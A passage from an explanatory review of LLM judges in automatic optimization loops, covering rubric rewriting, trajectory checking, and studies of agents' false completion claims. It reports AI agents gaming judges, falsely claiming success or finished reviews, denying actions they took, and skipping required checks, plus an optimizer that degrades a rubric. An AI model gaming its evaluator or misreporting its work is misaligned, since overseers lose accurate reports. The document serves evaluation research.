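Developers who have human labels can improve a rubric automatically. One model rewrites the judge's instructions, a program compares the new scores with the labels, and the system keeps whichever version comes closest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a single-author field report, describes what went wrong in several months of running such loops on commercial contracts, legal compliance and code.

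In an early prototype, a judge rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. The optimizer, the model that rewrote the judge's instructions, replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". With no criteria, the judge returned prose instead of the fields the program expected. The program couldn't parse the prose, so it silently recorded a 3 for everything. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings, then fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the empty rubric as the best version so far.

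An invented set of five programs shows how this can happen.

| Program | Human rating | Working judge | Default rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The working judge's errors total 6, an average of 1.2. The judge is too generous, but it rates D, the best program, highest. The default ratings have an average error of only 0.6, because people's ratings cluster around 3, but they don't distinguish between the programs. A developer could guard against this by counting unreadable replies separately and requiring a new rubric to beat a constant score.

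### Six rounds of rewriting

Wahi later tried to bring a code judge's ratings of 54 software directories closer to the reference ratings. The table shows the share of ratings that matched exactly and the mean absolute error after each round.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches (%) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (first rubric) | 46.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4 | 0.69 |
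| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in interface code | 42.6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewording the rubric did not help. Adding rules about memory leaks was reasonable, since the judge had given 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would eventually crash from unreleased memory, while a human expert gave it 1. But a rule about one defect can correct scores only for programs that have that defect, and it may also change the judge's scores for other programs.

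The last round changed only the order of the output, not the wording of the rubric. A language model writes one word at a time, so the score can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first. An explanation written after the score can only justify a number that the judge has already chosen.

This change takes little effort and is worth making, but the evidence for it is limited. On 54 directories, round 6 produced five more exact matches than round 5 and three more than round 1. Each figure comes from a single run, and every judge came from one model family. A judge that already reasons at length before replying may benefit less.

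The labels are a bigger problem. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi tuned a model to score within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, then used it to label the other 39. Most of the table therefore shows how closely one model agrees with another. If the labelling model also wrote an explanation before each score, round 6 may have brought the judge's scores closer to that model's without making them more accurate. Wahi acknowledges this and calls it an instance of the practice the report argues against.

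The final judge had matched 12 of the 15 ratings (80%) in the set of directories used for tuning. If these are the 15 that the engineers rated, it matched only 16 of the 39 that the model labelled, about 41%. Wahi attributes the difference to overfitting, meaning that the instructions fit the tuning set too closely. That is plausible, but disagreement between the engineers and the labelling model could produce the same gap.

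Errors can also arise when reviewers' judgments are converted into test labels. In one of Wahi's compliance tests, the program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked some violations as compliant. The agent under test correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge followed the faulty label and counted this as an error. Because of that one wrong score, the optimizer permanently deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

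Deterministic checks also had errors. One compared the passage an agent quoted with the passage a reviewer had marked, and required the shared words to make up at least half of all the words that appeared in either. If the reviewer marks 40 words and the agent quotes only the 15 that matter, the overlap is $15/40 = 0.375$, and the check fails a correct answer every time.

### An acceptance rule for automatic changes

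Wahi's remedy is to let the judge veto a change but never to let it approve one alone. Let $S$ be the current instructions and $p$ a proposed edit. $M(p)$ is 1 if the edit passes a set of mechanical checks, $T(p)$ is 1 if a reviewing judge approves it, and $R$ is the measured pass rate on the training cases. The system keeps the edit only if

$$M(p) = 1,\qquad T(p) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S),$$

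where $S \oplus p$ means the instructions with the edit applied.

The mechanical checks come first because they use almost no compute. They reject an edit that changes more than two instructions or adds more than one example, unless a larger restructuring is justified, in which case the limit on instructions rises to five. They also reject an edit that tells the agent to use tools it shouldn't have, or that changes the required output format. A check like the last one would stop a rubric from turning into a placeholder. The reviewing judge then checks, for example, whether a new rule would still be correct for cases outside the test set. Finally, the system runs the whole test again, which in one recorded case used about 45 million tokens, compared with 15,000 for writing and reviewing the edit.

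Over about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi counts 13 edits or results that these checks stopped. In six cases, the mechanical checks and the reviewing judge had both approved an edit that then lowered the measured pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence for the third condition, because it shows that reading an edit is not enough to tell how it will work. The count of 13 is slightly too high, because it includes the placeholder rubric, which according to the rest of the report got past the automatic checks until a person noticed it.

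The third condition uses the same training cases that the optimizer sees, so an edit that just memorises them can pass. To detect this, Wahi sets aside some cases at the start that the models never see, and the system records only the overall pass rate on them. If the training rate rises while the held-out rate doesn't, the system issues a warning. The best result came from a set of 100 contract cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. Wahi thinks the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one case. Most of the other sets had four to eight held-out cases or none.

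Several problems remain. The reviewing judge is a language model, and it reads text that another model wrote to get past it. After a rejection, the optimizer gets up to three attempts and keeps a record of each objection, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer without improving the edit. The optimizer's instructions also allowed four changes and three examples per edit, while the mechanical checks normally allowed two changes and one example, so the system sometimes rejected edits for breaking limits that the optimizer had not been given.

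Wahi found no mechanical way to correct how a judge weighs the importance of issues, either. In one contract, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not mentioning a stray semicolon. An agent that can read the answer key can get a perfect score without doing the task, so it must not have access to the key.

### Edits that correct some grades and spoil others

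A natural way to improve a rubric is to revise it using the cases the judge got wrong. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a model the current rubric, the misjudged cases and their true labels, and asks for a new version. The new rubric has to describe evidence a judge can observe, so that it doesn't just record the answers to those cases. The system then keeps the version whose judgments agree most with the labels on separate validation cases.

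However, a rubric edit can make many correct scores wrong without lowering overall agreement. Suppose a judge grades essays from 1 to 6 and gives too many 4s. A stricter definition of a 4 moves some overrated essays down to 3, where they belong, but also some that deserved their 4. Wahi's third condition has the same problem, because it would accept an edit that corrected five cases and broke five others.

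Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, measure the two effects separately. At the boundary between 3 and 4, each essay has a yes-or-no question: does it deserve more than a 3? An edit to the rubric has a fix rate and a break rate for the judge's answers to this question, just as revision has for the generator's answers. In their example, an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions, a rate of 0.30, and spoils 2 of 80 right ones, a rate of 0.025. By the earlier formula, the net gain over the 100 decisions is

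$$0.20(0.30) - 0.80(0.025) = 0.04.$$

Scoring every essay again for every possible edit takes a lot of computation, so Pu and colleagues train a model on the measured effects of earlier edits. In each round, the model predicts both rates for up to five proposed edits, and the system tests only the most promising one. The model bases its predictions partly on the current rubric, because a new rule can work differently once other rules have changed.

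The selected edit must then pass a test on essays that weren't used to choose it. Pu and colleagues require statistical confidence that it corrects at least 80% of the targeted errors and spoils no more than 8% of the right decisions at the boundaries they check. The edit in the example would fail. At 95% confidence for each requirement, even a perfect edit must be tested on at least 14 wrong decisions and 36 right ones, because $0.8^{14}$ and $0.92^{36}$ are both just below 0.05. Each round uses a fresh set of labelled essays, so a developer with 100 labelled essays could test only one or two edits.

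Pu and colleagues tested the method with three graders on three collections of student work, using three measures of grading quality. It came first in 20 of the 27 comparisons. The largest reported gain was for GPT-5 mini on essays scored from 1 to 6, where the share of exactly correct scores rose from 18.2% with the original rubric to 46.7%. The best competing method reached 24.1%. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so the original rubric was barely better than chance, and the improved grader still missed the exact score on more than half the essays. On one set of short answers, a competing method worked better with Llama 3.1 8B, producing exactly correct scores 33.1% of the time against 29.5%.

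### When the system learns the rubric

Checking a judge against labelled past answers may not reveal a weakness that a generator later learns to exploit. One of Wahi's judges checked whether an agent's reasons matched a reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain key terms. The optimizer's instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

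One way to look for this is to score the results with a judge that didn't guide the changes. *Autorubric* (2026) used rubric scores from Gemini 3 Flash to improve the instructions for an agent that writes reviews. When GPT-5.4 mini graded newly written reviews, its scores rose too, from 0.58 with the original instructions to 0.74 with the improved ones. Instructions written by experts scored 0.78. The gain therefore didn't depend entirely on one judge's preferences, but the two judges could still share a bias, since both are language models.

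Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, used a similar check to catch a case of gaming. Their system revises an agent's skills and the measure that scores them at the same time. It builds the measure from small detectors, each for one kind of defect, and fits it to only ten reference examples. On a report-writing task, the agent's revised skills began to exploit the report rubric. An independent judge detected this, and the researchers repaired the measure by adding one detector. A task-aware judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

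A model again gave the final verdict, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would prefer the new reports. The measure depended on the few reference examples, and it degenerated into a detector with no useful content when Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied it to them.

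## Judging an agent's steps as well as its reply: a support-desk test

An agent that uses tools can break the rules and still write a good reply. Suppose the online shop's agent refunds a customer without first checking whether she is eligible. If she is, she gets the right amount and an accurate message, and a judge that reads only the message will find no error. The missing check shows up only in the trajectory, which records the agent's tool calls, their results and the final reply. Skipping the check still matters because the next customer may not be eligible.

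In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on this kind of fault. The experiment is small and simulated, but it includes a control to show which judges only appear to detect faults.

### A refund desk with known faults

The simulated agent has seven tools, which let it look up a customer, an order or a refund policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and reply. A written procedure requires it to confirm eligibility before paying, refund exactly the authorised amount, and claim nothing in the reply that the tools' results don't support. The refund tool doesn't enforce this procedure, so an agent can skip the eligibility check and still issue a refund.

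A fixed script handles every request correctly in six steps. Some requests should end in a refund, either full or reduced by a restocking fee. The rest should be escalated, for example because the return period has expired. To create a faulty run, a program makes one change to a correct run and replays it, so that the tools' results stay consistent with the changed step. Nobody has to label the runs, because the program records which fault it inserted and where.

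The test set has 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six kinds of fault, 400 in all. Four kinds leave the reply identical to the one in the correct run. Of the other two, one cuts the run short with a holding message and the other adds an invented promise to the reply.

Two of the judges used the same open model, Qwen2.5 14B, which has 14 billion parameters. One read only the customer's request and the final reply, and was instructed not to treat unseen steps as faults. The other read the whole trajectory and checked each step against the procedure.

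### Recall without detection

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. The reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76% on the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It can't have detected these faults, because it read exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one, so recall alone would overstate its skill.

Mohammadi's control compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Let $F_i$ be 1 if the judge flags faulty run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $C_i$ be the same for the matching correct run. Over $n$ pairs, the paired discrimination is

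$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - C_i),$$

the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the correct runs they came from. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, although its recall is 100%. The table gives both measures, with paired discrimination in percentage points. (It covers the 251 faulty runs whose correct version was also in the test set.)

| Inserted fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only recall (%) | Reply-only paired | Step-checking recall (%) | Step-checking paired |
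|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | 34 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | no | 34 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | no | 76 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | yes | 100 | +66 | 96 | +96 |
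| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50 | +16 | 18 | +18 |

The reply-only judge's recall varied because it flagged some kinds of correct replies. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. The program could introduce a skipped eligibility check or an excessive refund only where a refund was due. The judge flagged most of those runs even when nothing was wrong, so its 74% recall reflects the kind of request rather than the fault.

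Dividing the faults by their consequences doesn't solve this problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing action and 45% of those that didn't, which suggests that it notices serious faults. But in the paired comparison those figures fall to 39 and 5 points, and the two faults that change the reply account for all of what remains.

Recall also changed without any change in the judge's ability. In October, Mohammadi reran the reply-only prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four unchanged-reply faults dropped to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination was zero both times.

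### Five judges on the same runs

Mohammadi also tested a smaller model (Llama 3.1 8B), a majority vote over three runs of the step-checking judge, and a program with eight fixed rules.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged (%) | Correct runs flagged (%) | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, reply only | 61.3 | 33 | +16 |
| 14B model, checking each step | 85.7 | 0 | +83 |
| The same, majority of three | 84.3 | 1 | +81 |
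| 8B model, checking each step | 99.0 | 100 | −1 |
| Eight fixed rules | 66.7 | 0 | +60 |

The 8B model has the highest recall but is useless as a detector, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Yet it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Its reports could have helped an agent repair those runs, but using the model would also have sent every correct run back for repair. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, so a better prompt might have helped.

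The fixed rules caught every fault of four of the six kinds, but none of the other two kinds, which no rule covered. Mohammadi later added a ninth rule requiring tool calls to follow the script's exact sequence. It caught all 50 runs with a duplicate order lookup and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a model operated the desk, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed, often because the agent had escalated a case more than once. A deterministic check is consistent, but it can still be too strict for agents that reach a good outcome by another route.

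### When few runs are faulty

Three quarters of the runs in this test are faulty. In a working shop, most runs would be fine, and the judge's false alarms would then outnumber its correct flags. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that are faulty, $r$ the judge's recall and $a$ the share of correct runs it flags. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Suppose 5% of runs are faulty. For the reply-only judge, this gives

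$$\frac{0.05(0.613)}{0.05(0.613) + 0.95(0.33)} \approx 0.09.$$

Out of 1,000 runs, 50 are faulty and the judge flags about 31 of them. It also flags about 314 of the 950 correct runs, so only 9% of its flags are right. Random flags would be right 5% of the time.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that result is also consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, only about 55% of its flags would be right. A shop would need several hundred correct runs to estimate the rate more precisely.

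Excessive flagging also happens outside Mohammadi's simulation. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to provoke policy violations in tool-using agents. Two of its researchers checked 207 verdicts from the judge used for four of the policies. The judge flagged 77% of the cases, but the researchers found violations in only 20%. It missed 4 violations and wrongly flagged 121 cases, so about a quarter of its flags were correct.

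Training against the judge's verdicts then made things worse. Under one policy, the violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked for changes actually made without the customer's confirmation found none among them. The trained model had learned to provoke behaviour that the judge would flag.

### Invented promises

The step-checking judge did badly on one fault that a careful reader could catch. The program added one of four sentences to a correct reply, each promising something different: a replacement, a cancelled subscription, a €10 voucher or a courier. Nothing in the trajectory supported these promises, and the procedure in the judge's prompt forbids unsupported statements in the reply.

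The judge flagged the voucher all 8 times it appeared. It flagged the other three sentences once in 42 runs. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge went through the six steps, found each correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge's explanation mentioned the invented promise and accepted it.

Voting didn't help, because the three samples usually made the same mistake. In 32 of the 42 runs that the majority missed, none of the samples flagged the promise. Voting also took three times as long.

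A developer could give the reply its own check, like the earlier rubric item that asks the judge to quote any unsupported claim. Mohammadi didn't test such a check. It would need to be tested on several wordings of an invented promise, because the voucher sentence alone would have suggested that the judge catches such promises reliably.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two 14B judges differed in both their instructions and the information they received. To separate these effects, Mohammadi ran all four combinations in October, after publishing predictions for them. This time, the test included the correct version of every faulty run, which brought the number of correct runs to 141.

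| Judge sees | Judge's task | Correct runs flagged (%) | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Judge the reply | 22.7 | 0 | +46 |
| Reply | Check each step | 15.6 | −1 | +49 |
| Steps and reply | Judge the reply | 0 | +69 | +60 |
| Steps and reply | Check each step | 0 | +100 | +53 |

Changing a judge's instructions didn't make up for hiding the agent's steps, just as it didn't make up for hiding a source document. (The −1 comes from a single pair in which the model gave different answers to the same prompt.) When the steps were shown, even the judge asked to assess the reply caught all 100 refunds that lacked an eligibility check or exceeded the authorised amount. It caught only 32 of the 50 requests with an invented product code and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

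The instruction to check each step helped the judge detect faults that had not affected the refund. A shop needs it only if it cares about those faults. A repeated lookup wastes a little time, but skipping the policy could cause a wrong refund on another order. The instruction didn't improve detection of invented promises, where paired discrimination was 18 points with it and 26 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

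### Faults that agents make by themselves

Mohammadi created each fault artificially by making one change at one step, and all the model judges are small. To see which faults arise naturally, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests at the desk. The fixed rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early.

The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13 runs, although it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops in the same October session. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read like a resolution. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those. The samples are too small to rank the judges, and the model was judging its own work. Still, the results show that a judge's high score on inserted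 faults may not carry over to faults an agent makes itself.

Faults that leave the outcome intact also occur naturally. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined successful runs on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the successes involved a procedural violation, such as skipping a required policy check.

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested stronger judges on natural errors. They collected 1,000 trajectories from five models doing research, tool-use and customer-service tasks, and experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. Twenty models then labelled the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning on, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps. But it identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories.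 On the customer-service tasks, the figures were 83.4% and 63.6%.

By contrast, when Mohammadi's 14B judge detected a fault involving a step the agent had carried out, it named the exact step in all 209 cases. Its task was much easier, because each run contained one clear violation of a short procedure. Natural errors lead to further errors, and people don't always agree on which came first. (Fan and colleagues' experts independently gave the same label to 89.1% of steps.) In a loop, finding the first error matters because a repair that starts at a later step leaves the cause in place.

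The two strongest judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail tended to label too many steps as correct, while the judge in *PROBE* flagged too many violations. So a developer can't assume which way a judge will err on a new task.

Imperfect step labels can still help a judge choose among attempts. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning pick one of eight attempts at each research question. It picked a correct one 56.6% of the time when it judged only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 77.4%. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the gain was probably four questions, but all five judges in the comparison improved.

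### False claims of completion

Mohammadi's invented promises resemble a fault that often occurs naturally, when an agent reports work it hasn't done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The benchmark checks the final state of a simulated database. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's closing message claimed success, for instance by confirming a refund that wasn't in the database. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

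Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, then assessed whether the agents had completed their tasks. Advani measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message and 0.63 with a full specification of the task. The judges gave better scores to runs that ended with confident claims, much as other judges marked down answers that expressed doubt.

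These judges are no longer current. The paper also tested them on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, but that test is less informative because it compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. The agent failed the task in both groups, so even a judge that correctly recognised every failure would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The judges' AUROC was at most 0.54.

Advani recommends a simple classifier that learns which words and phrases are typical of false successes. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that it hadn't seen in training. Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published recall and precision imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of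 the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, and the classifier's is still higher than the judge's.

The classifier would be a risky target for a loop, though, because it responds to wording. When Advani rewrote admitted failures in a confident style, 20% to 25% of both judges' and classifiers' verdicts changed. The classifier's AUROC also fell to about 0.69 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should review.

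An agent can also deny an action it took. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested simulated banking agents and found 287 runs that broke a conduct rule. In 26% of them, two judges agreed that the agent's message denied what the agent had done. Typically, the agent cancelled a credit agreement after the deadline and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A judge that saw only the message would find a correct statement of the rule.

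An agent sometimes claims to have finished a task when it already has evidence that it hasn't. In *RUIBench* (2026), which has coding agents control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Those figures are recall, so they don't show how often the judge would reject a finished task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), some judges of phone agents accepted a screen that merely resembled the goal, and others missed a success because the proof was in an earlier screenshot.

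Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided part of this difficulty by using a program to establish what the agent had done. They asked 12 current models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. The program checked the tool calls and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the program's list of read and unread files, without seeing the trajectory.

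In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The share that misled the reader, by claim or omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates for everyday work may be lower.

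The false claims hid missed defects. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished. In a loop, the program could send its list straight back to the agent to show which files it still has to read. Smyth and colleagues measured single runs and didn't try this.

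## Judges that demand or gather evidence

A developer can make it harder for an agent's false claims to pass by basing the verdict on evidence other than the agent's own account. Suppose the shop's agent writes to the customer with the opened headphones, "I have checked your order and issued €60 in store credit." Here are three ways to check that claim:

1. A judge reads the log and credits only what a tool result confirms. If the log contains no result from the credit tool, the judge can't mark the credit as issued, whatever the message claims.
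2. A program compares the log with rules that someone wrote beforehand, such as "look up the order before issuing credit". The fixed rules at the simulated refund desk worked this way.
3. A judge with its own tools investigates. It can query the shop's database and see whether the credit is there.

Nearly all the recent tests of these designs used them only to score finished runs. One study used a judge's findings to train an agent. None sent the findings back to a generator for revision, so the results show how well the designs detect unsupported work, but not how a generator would respond to the findings.

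### A checklist that ignores the agent's claims

In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) wanted to measure how much progress an agent had made on a task it failed. They worked mainly with SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which an official program tests the agent's finished files and returns a pass or fail. Their method has four steps.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the task's instructions and the official tests, then writes a checklist of 4 to 15 requirements. It never sees a run, so it can't fit the list to what one agent happened to do.
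2. A program rejects any item that doesn't quote the instructions word for word.
3. GPT-5.4 mini reads the checklist and the log of a run, and labels each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Only tool outputs and file contents displayed in the log count as evidence. "Abstain" means that the log doesn't settle the question.
4. A script computes the score from the labels and leaves out the abstentions:

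$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes} + \text{no}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{yes} + \text{no}}{\text{all items}}.$$

In one run, the log supported all nine items on the checklist, but the official program rejected the file that the agent had saved. The judge may have read the log correctly, because the fault was in the file and didn't appear in the log. Qin and colleagues handle such cases by adding the official result as one more item, which lowers the score from 9 out of 9 to 9 out of 10. That is reasonable for measuring progress, but a loop that stops once the score reaches 8 out of 10 would still accept the rejected file, so a failed official test should block acceptance whatever the score.

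Over 4,455 runs, the checklist score had an AUROC of 0.689 for telling passes from failures, compared with 0.619 when the same judge gave each run one overall score. This advantage is uncertain, because when Qin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same runs, the gain was 0.056, with an interval that includes zero (−0.002 to 0.118). A checklist of five generic questions reached only 0.613, so splitting one judgment into several doesn't seem to help unless the items come from the task.

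When five annotators compared runs of the same task, the checklist score also matched their preferences more often than the overall score did (73% against 61%). But people also had trouble judging success from logs. They rated progress at an average of 8.86 out of 10 for passing runs and 7.88 for failing runs.

The researchers tested whether the judge used the evidence by taking 218 items it had marked "yes" and replacing the decisive value in the log with a plausible wrong one. The judge changed 73.5% of its labels to "no" and another 4.6% to "abstain". It left the remaining 22% at "yes", so requiring a judge to count only recorded evidence doesn't guarantee that it checks the evidence properly.

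### What abstaining does to a score

Letting a judge abstain when it lacks evidence should make its defect reports more precise. If the log doesn't show whether the agent issued the credit, a judge that has to choose between "yes" and "no" will sometimes report a defect that isn't there. If the judge abstains, the generator should produce the missing evidence, perhaps by looking up the customer's balance, and leave the work unchanged.

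The number of abstentions depends on how much the log records. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the judge abstained on 42% of items. In 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, both runs got the same score. In one pair, both runs met all three requirements the checklist had taken from the bug report, and only the official tests distinguished them. The method did better on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where it scored the successful run higher in 40 of 69 pairs and lower in 2.

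Missing evidence is also a weak sign of failure. When Qin and colleagues counted every abstention as a "no", the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs grew from 0.338 to 0.445. Both figures include the official result. They kept the original rule because an item may be satisfied even when the log lacks the evidence to decide it.

That choice suits an evaluator but could cause trouble in a loop. Suppose a run has ten requirements, with six marked "yes", two "no" and two "abstain". Its score is $6/8 = 0.75$. If the next run doesn't display the two failed results, the judge has to abstain on them, and the score rises to $6/6 = 1$ even though the work hasn't improved. Coverage would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, so a loop that used this score would also need a minimum coverage.

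Qin and colleagues warn of a related danger, that an agent trained against the checklist could learn to fabricate tool outputs or produce text that matches an item's wording. They release the method as an evaluator and advise against using it as a training reward until someone has studied how well it works in that role.

### Answers that the agent never verified

An agent can give a true answer without having checked it. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents that operate a web browser do this. They wrote 220 requests about real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, and listed what an agent would have to see on the site to justify an answer to each one. For a question about a protection plan, the list might include the plan's price and coverage, without prescribing which pages to open.

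In one task, an agent had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition and offers resources for managing it. Its screenshots showed only a page of search results with loosely related titles such as "Diabetes Burnout". The answer is plausible and may be true, but the agent had seen nothing on the site to support it.

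The judge works only from the screenshots the agent collected. It lists the visible evidence, matches the required evidence and the answer's claims to that list, and then decides whether the evidence supports them. This produces three success rates, each stricter than the last. The table gives the percentages for the 70 English requests.

| Agent | Answer appears to complete the task | Agent also saw the required evidence | Evidence also supports the answer's main claims |
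|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1 | 70.0 | 55.7 |
| Claude | 80.0 | 57.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT | 70.0 | 61.4 | 51.4 |

Gemini appeared to succeed on 61 requests. On 12 of these it hadn't seen the required evidence, and on another 10 it had seen the evidence but made claims that went beyond it. The ranking also depends on the measure. Claude is ten points ahead of GPT in the first column but almost 16 points behind in the last.

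These figures depend on a model judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, but it has better support than most, having agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 126 runs (kappa 0.86). Depending on the length of the run, agreement was 89% to 97% when the judge wrote the evidence down first and 58% to 72% when it worked directly from the screenshots. The written list can lose details, though. In one case a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's list left out the visual details, so the later steps treated the claims as unsupported.

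Three people also reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had labelled as looking successful but missing required evidence. All three agreed that evidence was missing in 25 of them. This suggests that the judge rarely applies the label wrongly, but the review can't be used to estimate how many unsupported answers the judge passed.

Nam and colleagues used the judge only to evaluate finished runs. They acknowledge that the judge may give too little credit to an answer that combines what the agent saw with ordinary common sense. If the judge objected to such an answer in a revision loop, the objection would be fairly harmless if the agent responded by opening the relevant page, but more damaging if the agent deleted a true and useful statement to avoid having to support it.

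### A program that checks where the agent looked

Claims that something doesn't exist are especially hard to judge from their wording alone. If the shop's agent tells a customer "We have no record of your order", the sentence is the same whether the agent searched every system or only one.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with a program that compares the agent's recorded searches with a list of places it should have checked. The test data come from a simulated company with 72 people, nine systems such as email and a company wiki, and 22,530 events over 60 days. In one question, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether anyone had created a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie on a certain date. The page existed and was one of eleven items on the program's list, but the agent never opened it. The agent replied that Jamie had created no such page and cited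 a plausible meeting and a different page as support.

Flynt gave the question and the agent's reply to two language models, without the search log or the right answer. Kimi-K2.6 scored the reply 0.9 and praised it for checking all the wiki activity on that date. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. The program gave 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search. For questions about absence, the search counts for 70% of the total, so the combined score was

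$$0.3(0) + 0.7(0.273) = 0.191.$$

The comparison shows that a judge can't verify a search it hasn't seen, just as it can't check an answer against source documents it hasn't seen. It doesn't show that a program is better than a model judge, because neither model had the search log. A judge that could read both the log and the list of required places might have noticed the gap. The agent's answer was also wrong, so a simple answer key would have caught it. The program has an advantage over an answer key when an agent correctly reports that a page doesn't exist after looking in only one place, because the key would pass that agent.

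To do this, the program needs a good deal of information in advance:

- the systems or documents an agent must search before it can claim that something is absent
- the date up to which evidence counts, and the date of every document
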